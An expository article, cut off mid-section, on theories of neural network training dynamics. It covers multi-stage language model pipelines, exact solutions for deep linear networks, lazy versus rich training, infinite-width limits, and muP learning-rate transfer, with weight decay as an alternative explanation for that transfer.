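# Theories of training dynamics, from toy models to multi-stage frontier training

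## The training pipeline and what a theory of it would have to predict

A theory of training dynamics describes, usually mathematically, how a neural network changes as it learns. The network is a function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which form a vector θ. Training starts with random weights and changes them in many small steps, each meant to reduce a measure of error called the loss. Given the architecture, the data, the loss and the settings of the training algorithm, the theory predicts outcomes such as how fast the loss falls or which skills appear first.

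The best-developed theories describe small networks trained on a fixed dataset with one objective, but developers train large language models in a sequence of stages, called the training pipeline. The data change at every stage, and the objective changes more than once. Most companies publish little about their pipelines, but two open releases describe theirs in detail. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents models from the Allen Institute for AI with 7 and 32 billion parameters (weights). *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, 2026) covers six models, the largest with 375 billion parameters.

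### The stages in order

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x, the model assigns each possible answer y a probability π_θ(y | x). This is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the answer tokens before it. The model, viewed as a distribution over answers, is called a *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning.

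Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token of a very large fixed body of text, D. It minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim D}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\Big],$$

which is small when the model gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next. There is no prompt, or equivalently the prompt is empty. Olmo 3 32B went through 5.5 trillion tokens this way and the K2 flagship through 15.1 trillion.

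Mid-training keeps the same objective but uses a smaller, more carefully chosen set of text, with more mathematics, code and worked reasoning. Developers also use this stage to lengthen the input that the model can handle. For the K2 flagship, mid-training used about 1.9 trillion tokens and raised the input limit from 8,000 tokens to 512,000. It also included records of AI agents carrying out tasks, which developers previously saved for later stages.

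In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), each training example pairs a prompt with a good answer. The loss is still the negative log-probability, −log π_θ(y | x), but it counts only the answer's tokens. SFT for the 32B reasoning version of Olmo 3 used about 2.25 million such examples, most with long chains of reasoning written by other models.

Preference optimization uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, a preferred one y⁺ and a worse one y⁻. The standard offline method, direct preference optimization (DPO), maximizes the average of log σ(z), where σ is the logistic function and

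$$z = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}.$$

Here π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from the start of the stage, and β is a constant. The quantity z grows when the model raises the preferred answer relative to the other one, compared with where it began. (Olmo 3 also divides each term by the length of its answer.)

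Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) dispenses with ready-made answers. The model writes its own, and an automatic check gives each a score r(x, y), the *reward*. For Olmo 3, a program compares a mathematical answer with the known solution, and code has to pass a set of tests. For open-ended chat another language model hands out the score, so "verifiable" is a slight stretch there. The objective is the average reward,

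$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

The model appears inside the expectation. When its weights change, so do the answers it trains on, and this is what *policy-dependent data* means. In practice developers replace the raw reward with an *advantage*, the reward minus what the model would typically get on that prompt. Olmo 3 follows GRPO (group relative policy optimization) in taking the average over a group of answers to the same prompt as the typical value. Many recipes also subtract a *KL penalty*, a constant times

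$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

which grows as the policy moves away from the reference model. Ettinger and colleagues left it out and saw no instability as a result.

This order is common but not required. The K2 Team used reinforcement learning to train five copies of its flagship model, each for a different area, such as search or scientific reasoning. It then merged their weights into a single model and did the supervised fine-tuning last.

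### One formula for every stage

All of these objectives lead to updates of the same shape:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim q(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,w(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big].$$

The gradient ∇ log π_θ(y | x) is the direction in weight space that makes answer y more likely. The distribution q determines which answers are sampled, and the weight w sets how strongly the update raises or lowers each answer's probability. The idea goes back at least to the 2024 paper by Shao and colleagues that introduced GRPO, and *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) gives a token-by-token version.

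For pretraining, mid-training and SFT the formula is immediate: q is the dataset and w is 1. For DPO, differentiating log σ(z) gives

$$\beta\,\sigma(-z)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\big],$$

so the preferred answer carries a positive weight and the other an equal negative one. The factor σ(−z) shrinks towards zero once the model separates the pair by a wide margin, and such pairs stop mattering. For RLVR, the identity ∇π = π ∇ log π turns the gradient of J into an average of r ∇ log π over the model's own answers. Putting the advantage in place of r reduces the noise without changing the expected direction.

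| Stage | Source of answers, q | Weight, w | Amount of data for Olmo 3 32B (reasoning version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | fixed text | 1 | 5.5 trillion tokens |
| Mid-training | fixed, selected text | 1 | two merged runs of 100 billion tokens, then 100 billion for long inputs |
| SFT | fixed example answers | 1 | 45.2 billion tokens |
| DPO | fixed pairs | +βσ(−z) for the preferred answer, −βσ(−z) for the other | 200,000 pairs |
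| RLVR | the model itself | advantage | about 105,000 prompts, with newly sampled answers |

A single method can combine features of two rows. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), on another family of open models, describes a 70-billion-parameter model trained with both DPO on fixed pairs and online DPO, where the pairs come from the model's own samples. Online DPO has the weights of preference optimization but the q of reinforcement learning.

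Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take the unification further in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*. Suppose the reward is 0 or 1 and the model solves a prompt with probability p. If each correct answer is weighted by 1/p and each wrong one by zero, the update becomes ordinary likelihood training on the model's own correct answers. With this weighting, they can mix web text, demonstrations and freshly generated answers in one training run, and they treat the usual stages as one schedule among many. If this holds up at scale, the boundaries between stages are an engineering convention, and a theory of training need not be built around them.

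The formula gives only the direction in which the weights move. How far they move depends mostly on the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into steps), the learning rate (the step size) and the number of steps. AdamW, the usual optimizer, divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so multiplying every w by ten would change very little. The learning rate does matter, and for Olmo 3 32B it peaked at 6 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining. The SFT model was an average of two models, trained at 1 × 10⁻⁴ and 5 × 10⁻⁵. DPO ran at 7 × 10⁻⁸, more than 8,000 times lower than the pretraining peak.

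Smaller settings also change between stages. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) follows the published recipe for a 1-billion-parameter model of the earlier OLMo 2 series, in which weight decay, a steady pull of the weights towards zero, is 0.1 in mid-training, 0 in SFT and DPO, and 0.01 in RLVR. Treating q as the model itself is also an approximation. The machines that generated answers for Olmo 3 received new weights partway through generation, so a single long answer could come from several successive versions of the policy.

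### What changes from stage to stage

Classical analyses start from random weights with known statistics. Every stage after pretraining starts from the weights the previous stage produced, and the loss is a poor summary of those weights. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares 1-billion-parameter models pretrained with different amounts of weight decay. The model with weight decay 0.1 had the best pretraining loss, 2.6088, but the models with 0.3 and 1.0, whose losses were 2.6208 and 2.7064, did noticeably better on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that extra pretraining can make the fine-tuned model worse. A theory of the pipeline needs a richer description of the weights at the end of each stage, and it isn't obvious what that description should contain.

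The results of reinforcement learning also depend on its starting point. When Ettinger and colleagues ran RLVR on a 7B model straight after SFT, its average over a set of benchmarks rose from 70.1 to 71.9. When they ran DPO between SFT and RLVR, the average rose to 72.7 after DPO and 74.1 after RLVR. This evidence is weak because each figure comes from one run and each RLVR run used prompts selected for its own starting model. The K2 Team applied its mathematics recipe to a late mid-training checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) of its smallest model. This caused entropy collapse, in which the model's answers lose their variety, and the team switched to alternating rounds of mathematics and coding.

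The change of objective also has effects of its own, as Olmo 3 shows. Giving an SFT-trained 7B model more supervised training on answers from a stronger model, Qwen3 32B, lowered its average score from 70.3 to 64.5. Using the same answers as the preferred half of DPO pairs, with answers from a much weaker model as the other half, raised the score to 72.9. The two experiments differed in the negative weight on bad answers, and in the step sizes and stopping points that come with each method. A theory based only on how much good data a model has seen would not predict these opposite results.

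Once the training data depend on the policy, they are no longer independent samples from a fixed distribution, as theories usually assume. If a model always or never solves a problem, every answer in the group has an advantage of zero, so the model gets no signal from that problem. Olmo 3's training code discards such groups. For the 7B model, the developers also removed in advance any prompt that the starting model solved more than 62.5% of the time. The model's current ability therefore influences which problems it trains on as well as which answers. A theory that predicts the course of training has to predict the data and the model together.

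Developers can use small experiments to choose many pretraining settings in advance, but they mostly tune the later stages by search. The Olmo 3 developers tried four learning rates for SFT on the 32B model, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, because, they write, theory for post-training, and for reinforcement learning in particular, "is less developed".

The quantity people want to know also changes. In pretraining it is the loss, which the training process measures anyway. In RLVR it is the reward, or accuracy on problems like the training ones. For a finished model it is behaviour: whether it follows instructions, refuses harmful requests or acts honestly in situations that no training stage contained. The objectives above have no term for most of this behaviour, and they can miss even simple problems. The K2 Team found that long training on extended tasks left its small models prone to repeating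 themselves in loops, and it added a short extra stage of preference training to suppress this.

### Five questions for any theory

Researchers have mostly studied these problems separately. Song and colleagues write that understanding has developed "one stage at a time", and *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language model theory, finds the work scattered across sub-topics. The most explicit recent programme for a general theory is *learning mechanics*. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a mathematical, experimentally testable account of the training process and of the representations, weights and performance that training produces. None of the paper's ten open directions for the next decade is devoted to multi-stage training, and reinforcement learning comes up only in a sub-question about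 where solvable models might apply.

Five questions show how much of the pipeline a given theory reaches:

1. Which stages does it cover?
2. What does it assume about the data? A fixed dataset is the usual assumption, and many results need far more than that.
3. What quantity does it predict: a training setting, a loss, a reward or a behaviour?
4. Did the prediction come before the run? A formula with a few free constants can fit almost any smooth curve afterwards.
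5. How large was the largest system on which anyone tested it?

*K2-Horizon* gives a rule that predicts a good learning rate for pretraining. The K2 Team tried many learning rates on dense models (models that use all their weights for every token) of several sizes, and found that the best rate fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of parameters. It used this rule to guide the settings of its full-size models before training them. The largest had 375 billion parameters, with about 24 billion active for any one token.

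It looks weaker on the question about data. The experiments held the ratio of training tokens to parameters fixed, but in the full-size runs that ratio ranged from about 640 tokens per active parameter for the flagship to about 5,800 for the 3.7B model. And since the search for the best learning rate took place at small scale, the flagship's successful run is evidence only that its rate was good enough. Finding out whether it was the best would have required training the flagship several times.

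## Deep linear networks, where training can be solved exactly

Each layer of an ordinary neural network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a fixed nonlinear function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A deep linear network leaves out the nonlinear functions. With two layers, its output is W₂W₁x, so it can compute only what a single matrix could. Its training is more complicated than that of a single matrix because gradient descent adjusts W₁ and W₂ separately, and the loss is non-convex as a function of both. The loss has saddle points, where the gradient is zero even though nearby weights give a lower loss. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025), which builds on deep linear networks to study ReLU networks, treats them as a tractable model of how depth itself affects learning.

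### One feature at a time

Most later work starts from a solution in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013). The solution assumes a squared-error loss and *whitened* inputs, whose coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Under these assumptions, the matrix of correlations between inputs and desired outputs contains everything the network can learn. The singular value decomposition splits this matrix into independent pieces, called features here. Each feature links one input direction to one output direction with a strength s.

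If the initial weights line up with these directions, the features do not interact, and two numbers describe the network's progress on each: a, the weight from the input direction into the hidden layer, and b, the weight from there to the output direction. The network has learned the feature when the product u = ab equals s. The loss for one feature is ½(s − ab)², and gradient descent with very small steps follows

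$$\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(s-ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(s-ab),$$

where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. The quantity a² − b² never changes, because both of its terms grow at the same rate. Small random weights make it close to zero, so take a = b, the *balanced* case. Then

$$\frac{du}{dt} = (a^2+b^2)(s-u) = 2u\,(s-u), \qquad u(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st}}{e^{2st}-1+s/u_0},$$

with u₀ the starting value of u. The factor s − u is the remaining error, which appears in ordinary linear regression too. The factor u comes from depth. Each layer's gradient contains the other layer's weight, so while both weights are small neither moves much. The result is an S-shaped curve: a long plateau, a fast rise, and a levelling off at s.

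The table gives the times for two features that start at u₀ = 0.001, with a one-layer network starting from zero for comparison.

| | 10% of target | 50% of target | 90% of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, s = 1 | t = 2.4 | t = 3.5 | t = 4.6 |
| Two layers, s = 0.1 | t = 12 | t = 23 | t = 34 |
| One layer, any s | t = 0.1 | t = 0.7 | t = 2.3 |

The one-layer network learns all features at the same pace. The two-layer network learns the strong feature first, and when that feature reaches 90% of its target, the weak one is still at about 2%. Each feature's rise is also short compared with the wait before it. Lowering the starting value from one thousandth to one millionth delays the strong feature's halfway point to t = 6.9, but the climb from 10% to 90% still takes 2.2 units of time. With many features of different strengths, the loss falls in a series of steps.

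Saxe and colleagues checked the formula on an artificial dataset of 32 items, each with 1,000 properties generated by a branching tree. The formula was a good approximation for a linear network that started with small random weights, which do not initially line up with the features. It also came close for a nonlinear tanh network, though they warned that this agreement probably depends on the problem.

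### Adding a second training stage

The equation doesn't require a small starting value. Suppose pretraining left a feature at 0.5 and fine-tuning has a target of 1. The feature then reaches 0.9 at t = 1.1, compared with t = 4.6 if it starts at 0.001. The difference of 3.5 is the time a network starting at 0.001 needs to reach 0.5, and it spends most of that time on the plateau.

This example flatters pretraining, because fine-tuning wants more of the same feature. Suppose instead that the new target is −1. A balanced network with a = b cannot produce a negative product, so u sinks towards zero and stays there. For unbalanced layers, with δ = a² − b², the same derivation gives

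$$\frac{du}{dt} = \sqrt{4u^2+\delta^2}\;(s-u),$$

and u can now pass through zero. But with δ = 0.001 it takes until t = 7.7 to reach −0.5, more than twice as long as learning the feature from scratch.

Braun, Dominé and colleagues (2022), in *Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge*, solved the problem for whole weight matrices and a broad class of starting weights, including those left by an earlier task. Their solution still requires whitened inputs and balanced layers. It confirms that reversing what a deep linear network has learned leads it into a saddle point, a problem that a one-layer network doesn't have. In simulations, small numerical errors push the deep network out after a long delay.

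They also found that related knowledge can fail to help. They trained a network on eight living things arranged in a tree, then taught it a new set of properties for the same eight items, again with a tree structure. It learned no faster than a network with random weights of similar size. Swapping just two neighbouring items in the original tree, such as the two fish, counts as a reversal and made learning much slower. The head start in the scalar example therefore depends on reusing particular directions, and a similar overall structure isn't enough to produce it.

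The solution implies that training to convergence on a new task erases every trace of the starting point from the function the network computes, including anything it learned from earlier tasks. The loss on task A after training on task B is half the squared distance between the two tasks' correlation matrices, plus a constant. We can therefore predict how much the network will forget over a sequence of tasks before training it on any of them. This prediction held for linear networks. In tanh and ReLU networks, the layers quickly became unbalanced, forgetting was typically worse, and the predicted amounts were no longer correct.

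### Lazy and rich training

When the imbalance δ is large, the square root in the last equation is almost constant, and du/dt ≈ |δ|(s − u). The plateau disappears, and all features approach their targets at the same exponential rate. For example, if a = 10, b = 0 and s = 1, the network learns the feature by moving b from 0 to 0.1, while a goes from 10 to 10.0005. The hidden layer barely changes, and the output layer learns to use what the hidden layer already computes. Theorists call this *lazy* training. In *rich* training, also known as feature learning, the hidden layer changes to suit the task. *From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024) solves the two-layer equations across the range between these extremes.

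Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, gave the general definition. Training is lazy if the network stays close throughout to its linearization around the initial weights θ₀,

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

The right-hand side is linear in the weights but can be a complicated function of x, the reverse of a deep linear network. Chizat and colleagues showed that almost any model trains lazily if its output starts near zero and is scaled by a large constant α, because the weights then need to move only by an amount of order 1/α. Lazy training is easy to analyze mathematically, but convolutional networks for image recognition did worse when they were made to train lazily, so laziness is unlikely to explain why deep learning works.

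Linear theory may still describe fine-tuning. Simon and colleagues point to recent evidence that language models are close to linear in their weights during fine-tuning. This is plausible because fine-tuning starts with useful features and takes small steps, and it would make this stage easier to analyse than pretraining.

Whether fine-tuning is lazy or rich can depend on choices made before pretraining, according to Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*. They study *diagonal* linear networks, in which each input coordinate has its own weights and never mixes with the others. The fine-tuning data are too few to determine the answer, so many settings of the coefficients fit them perfectly. Training selects the one with the smallest total penalty. For small initial weights, and an output layer reset to zero between the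 stages, the penalty on a coefficient z depends on

$$\kappa = 2(1+\lambda)\,|\beta|,$$

where β is the same coefficient after pretraining and λ, between −1 and 1, is higher the larger the first layer's initial weights were relative to the second's. When |z| is well below κ the penalty is about z²/2κ, so features that pretraining made strong are cheap to use. When |z| is well above κ the penalty grows roughly in proportion to |z|, which favours solutions with few active features.

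A large κ therefore encourages reuse, while a small κ encourages selectivity. Anguita and colleagues prove that no initialization provides both in full. At the extremes, the network can reuse old features with little adaptation, learn a sparse set of features regardless of pretraining, or (if the initial weights or the reset output weights are very large) do neither. A fourth, intermediate regime gives some of both benefits. A smaller first layer helps when the new task needs only a few of the pretrained features but, at least after perfect pretraining, hurts when the task needs all of them.

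To test this outside the solvable model, the paper pretrains an 18-layer image network on 98 of the 100 classes in a standard dataset and fine-tunes it on the other two, repeating this for fifty random choices of classes. Smaller initial weights in the early layers improved performance on new images after fine-tuning, although the ordering of individual settings was not always consistent. The experiment did not control how many old features the new classes needed, so it gives stronger support to the claim that initial scale matters than to the predicted trade-off. The theory also departs from practice by resetting the network's output to zero before fine-tuning, so that only the hidden layer carries anything over, whereas a language model enters SFT with its outputs intact.

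### Networks of infinite width

Lazy training first drew wide attention through a result about very wide networks. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, defined the kernel

$$K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta),$$

which measures how much a training step on example x′ changes the output at x. In a finite network K changes as the weights do. Jacot and colleagues proved that, under a common scaling of the weights, K stays fixed throughout training as the hidden layers become infinitely wide. With a squared loss the outputs then obey

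$$\frac{df(x)}{dt} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} K(x,x_i)\,\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big),$$

a linear equation with an exact solution, even though the network itself is nonlinear. Each hidden unit moves less and less as the width grows, but so many units move that the output still changes.

Whether a wide network reaches the lazy limit depends on how its output is scaled. In a two-layer network with m hidden units, multiplying the sum of their contributions by 1/√m gives the lazy limit. Multiplying it by 1/m makes the output smaller, so the weights have to move further, and the features still change during training however wide the network gets. Maximal-update parametrization (muP), a set of rules for carrying learning rates from small models to large ones, is based on the extension of this rich limit to deep networks.

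Theorists study infinite networks hoping to learn about finite ones. Simon and colleagues call the belief behind this approach the *Discretization Hypothesis*. Under this hypothesis, a practical network is a noisy, finite approximation to an infinite one, much as a weather simulation on a grid approximates a continuous atmosphere. Adding width and depth is like making the grid finer. On this view, finite size typically worsens performance and is worth accepting only because it saves data, memory and computation. Evidence that finite size has a general benefit that nothing else can provide would falsify the hypothesis, but this is hard to show because a defender can always look for another way to get the same benefit. Simon and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has yet made the hypothesis precise.

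It also leaves open which infinite network is the right one. The lazy and rich limits differ, as do two ways of taking depth to infinity. An infinite network can fit a fixed dataset perfectly, so theorists can't use that setup to learn how loss falls as models grow. To study that, they have to let the data and the number of weights grow together.

### What carries over to larger networks

A real pipeline violates nearly every assumption behind the exact solutions. Language models are nonlinear in both their inputs and their weights, and Simon and colleagues report that only special cases of such models have been solved so far, with no unified framework. Text is far from whitened, and none of the pipeline's objectives is a squared error. In reinforcement learning the data depend on the policy, so s would change along with u and the formula for u(t) would no longer apply. AdamW would also shorten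 the plateau considerably in the scalar model, because it would scale up the small gradients there.

The predicted times are therefore of no use for a language model, but the predicted order of learning has support beyond linear networks. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues found that networks begin by matching the overall distribution of answers while ignoring the input (*Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, 2024). They derived this phase exactly for deep linear networks with bias terms (adjustable constants added to a layer's output) and observed it in experiments. The review *Neural networks* (2023) notes that deep linear networks qualitatively reproduce how children learn to distinguish concepts, which psychologists had modelled with nonlinear networks. Simon and colleagues cite several studies in which nonlinear networks learned simpler functions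 before more complex ones. Singular learning theory offers a different account of learning in stages, based on the geometry of low-loss solutions.

The conserved quantity a² − b² comes from a symmetry, since doubling a and halving b leaves the output unchanged. ReLU layers and the attention layers of language models also have symmetries, each with a matching quantity that stays constant under very small steps and drifts predictably under ordinary training.

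There is also some evidence that early training has lasting effects. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge* (2023) shows that training a deep linear network first on a different data distribution affects how well it later generalizes. For nonlinear networks, the evidence includes Anguita and colleagues' experiments with images and with small Transformers (the architecture of language models) trained on modular addition. These systems are tiny by current standards, and all learned from fixed answers.

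## Maximal-update parametrization: carrying learning rates from small models to large ones

Developers choose the learning rate before a run starts, and for a large model they can't afford to try many values. The obvious economy is to find the best rate on a small model and reuse it. With ordinary settings this fails, because the best rate depends on the model's *width*, the number of units in each hidden layer. (In a Transformer, the width is the length of the vector that represents each token.)

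Lingle (2024), in *An Empirical Study of µP Learning Rate Transfer*, trained ordinary Transformers of three widths, with about 5 million to 1.2 billion parameters. These are the validation losses for three of the learning rates:

| Width | Rate 0.00098 | Rate 0.0039 | Rate 0.016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3.841 | 3.757 | **3.706** |
| 512 | 3.013 | **2.967** | 2.987 |
| 2,048 | **2.738** | 2.902 | 7.247 |

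Each fourfold increase in width lowered the best learning rate about fourfold, and the rate that suited the narrowest model ruined training for the widest. At width 2,048 the best rate was the lowest one tested, so the true optimum may be lower.

Maximal-update parametrization (muP) scales the initial weights and learning rates with width. The aim is for each training step to change each layer's output by about the same amount at any width. If this works, the best base learning rate stays roughly the same as width grows, so developers can tune a small model and reuse its settings on a large one, which is called hyperparameter transfer.

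### Why the rate should fall as one over the width

Take a hidden layer with n inputs, whose i-th output is

$$h_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} W_{ij}\,x_j .$$

The inputs x_j have a typical size that does not depend on n. The initial weights are random with variance 1/n, so each weight is about 1/√n in size. The n terms have random signs and mostly cancel, so their sum is about √n × 1/√n = 1.

Updates behave differently. For a single training example, the gradient for W_ij is g_i x_j, where g_i is the derivative of the loss with respect to h_i. Because Adam rescales each gradient by its running size, the first step keeps only the sign, and every weight moves by the learning rate η:

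$$\Delta W_{ij} = -\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\,\mathrm{sign}(x_j).$$

If the layer now sees the same example again, its output has changed by

$$\Delta h_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n}\Delta W_{ij}\,x_j = -\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\sum_{j=1}^{n}|x_j| ,$$

which is proportional to ηn. Nothing cancels, because the update came from x and every term has the same sign. At a fixed η, a layer twice as wide changes its output twice as much. To keep the change constant, η must fall as 1/n.

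This argument depends on *alignment* between the update and the layer's input. If the two were unrelated, the terms would cancel as they do for random weights, the change would grow only as √n, and the learning rate should scale as 1/√n. Alignment is perfect for a single example on the first step, but it has to be assumed for a batch of a million tokens halfway through training.

The other layers need different rules:

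| Layer | Initial variance | Adam learning rate | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input (token embeddings) | constant | η | looks up one vector per token, with no sum over the width |
| Hidden | 1/n | η/n | sums n aligned terms |
| Output | 1/n² | η/n | sums n aligned terms, and starts with smaller weights |

muP initializes the output weights with variance 1/n² instead of the usual 1/n, where n is the network's width. Training moves the hidden units in directions aligned with the output weights, so the products of the weights and these movements add up without cancelling. Their sum would grow as √n with the usual variance, but it stays constant with 1/n². muP also changes attention, where the model compares a query vector with a key vector by multiplying them entry by entry and summing. Transformers usually divide the result by √d, where d is the number of entries in each vector. muP divides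 by d because queries and keys become correlated during training.

In practice, n is the large model's width divided by the small model's. Suppose a search finds that the best learning rate at width 256 is 0.003. A model of width 4,096 is 16 times wider, so its hidden and output layers get 0.003/16, or about 0.00019, while its embeddings keep 0.003.

### The 2021 experiments and what followed

Greg Yang and Edward Hu first worked out muP for plain gradient descent. Later in 2021, in *Tensor Programs V*, they and their colleagues derived the rules for Adam and proposed tuning a small "proxy" model instead of the target model. They reasoned that muP networks approach the well-defined, rich infinite-width limit of the previous section as width grows. The curve of loss against base learning rate should then approach a fixed curve, and the best base learning rate should settle at a fixed value.

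The largest test in *Tensor Programs V* was on a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. The researchers ran a random search on a proxy of width 256, with about 40 million parameters, and copied the best settings to the large model. The search used 7% as much compute as pretraining the large model. The resulting model reached a validation loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a new run with GPT-3's original settings, and was comparable to the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the paper's evaluations.

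They acknowledged a flaw in the comparison. The muP model kept diverging in 16-bit arithmetic, so they trained it in 32-bit, but they lacked the resources to repeat the baseline that way. The test also shows only that the transferred settings beat one older set, not that they were the best for a model of that size. Showing that would have required a search at 6.7 billion parameters.

Lingle later ran such a search, with three learning rates on each of four models from 2 million to 10 billion parameters. The same base rate was best at every size. However, the rates were a factor of four apart, and the two best losses at 10 billion parameters were nearly equal, at 2.167 and 2.169. A finer search showed the optimum drifting slightly with width. Transfer failed in some variants, such as those with trainable scale factors in the normalization layers.

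### Who uses it

*Weight Decay May Matter More Than µP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) lists Cerebras-GPT, MiniCPM, Falcon-H1 and Cohere's Command A among the open models documented as using some variant of muP. These variants can differ widely. According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the Falcon-H1 developers tuned 35 multipliers, mainly for stability and performance rather than to transfer a learning rate across widths.

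The evidence that closed models use muP is indirect. OpenAI's GPT-4 report cites *Tensor Programs V*, and five of that paper's ten authors were at OpenAI. OpenAI therefore probably knew the method well, but the citation does not establish that GPT-4's developers used it. Kosson and colleagues add that configuration files for xAI's Grok-2 suggest it used muP, and that Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4.

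All of these models date from 2023 to 2025, so they are weak evidence about current practice. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026) describes a shift since 2025 from AdamW to Muon, which sets every nonzero singular value of each update matrix to one. The derivation above relies on Adam moving every weight by about η, so it does not carry over to Muon unchanged.

### What theorists have proved

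Keeping the size of the changes constant makes transfer plausible but does not prove it. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under µP* (Hayou, 2026) gives the first proof, for deep linear networks. The first and last layers stay at their random initial values, and gradient descent trains the L matrices between them on a squared loss. After any fixed number of steps, the network's output is a polynomial in the learning rate η. Under muP, the coefficients converge to constants as the width grows. The loss as a function of η therefore converges, and so does the best learning rate, provided that the limiting curve has a single lowest point.

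The first step shows how this works. Take one training example with target y and input x of dimension d, and let k = ‖x‖²/d. In a very wide network the output starts near zero, and after one step it is

$$f(x) \approx \eta\,L\,k\,y ,$$

since the terms with higher powers of η vanish. The best rate is 1/(Lk), which takes the output from zero to y in one step. At width n the best rate differs from this by an amount of order 1/√n. With the ordinary initialization of the output layer, the best rate instead falls to zero as the network widens.

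The theorem covers less of muP than the paper's title suggests. For plain gradient descent, muP leaves the learning rate of hidden layers unchanged as the width grows, and in this network it differs from standard practice only in initializing the output layer with smaller weights. The 1/n rule for Adam is the one that matters for language models, but Hayou supports it only with experiments on small ReLU networks.

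Even if the best learning rate converges, tuning a small model is useful only if the remaining error in the rate adds little to the loss. To make this precise, *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (Sakai and Imaizumi, 2026) uses a criterion from Ghosh and colleagues. Let a be the difference between the best loss at width n and the best loss at infinite width. Let c be the extra loss when an infinitely wide network is trained with the rate that was best at width n. Transfer is *fast* if c/a goes to zero as n grows.

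For a fixed number of steps, this usually holds in the model. The best learning rate at width n differs from its large-width limit by about 1/√n. The loss curve is flat at its minimum, so the extra loss c is about the square of that difference, 1/n, while a is about 1/√n. One exception is when the training inputs are all orthogonal and equally long. Then a and c shrink at the same pace, and transfer is not fast even though the best rate converges.

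When the number of steps T grows along with the width, they find that

$$\frac{c}{a} \;\propto\; \frac{T}{\sqrt{n}} ,$$

so transfer is fast if T grows more slowly than √n. They prove this for a linear network with one trainable matrix, under further conditions on the data.

Language models are trained in nearly the opposite regime. Lingle's largest model had a width of 8,192, whose square root is about 90, and trained for 90,000 steps. The theorem is about rates of growth and sets no limit at 90 steps, but the number of steps also grows faster than the theorem allows. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) reports that the number of steps grows roughly as n² when developers increase the data in proportion to the number of parameters. Kalra and Barkeshli note that the derivation of muP also assumes a fixed dataset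 and ignores *warmup*, the gradual increase of the learning rate at the start of a run, which was crucial for transfer in their experiments.

### Does weight decay do the work?

Measurements have largely contradicted the alignment assumption. Kosson and colleagues trained language models of up to 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens and recorded the alignment during training. They concluded that muP's assumption holds only briefly, and that weight decay makes learning rates transfer over the rest of the run.

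Their argument starts from how weight decay sets the size of updates. In the common version of AdamW, each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the weight decay coefficient, and then adds an update of about η per weight. For a matrix W with N entries, the updates add about η²N to the squared norm ‖W‖² at each step, and decay removes about 2ηλ‖W‖². After many steps the two balance:

$$\|W\|^2 \approx \frac{\eta N}{2\lambda}, \qquad \frac{\|\Delta W\|}{\|W\|} \approx \sqrt{2\eta\lambda} .$$

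The relative size of an update now depends only on the product ηλ.

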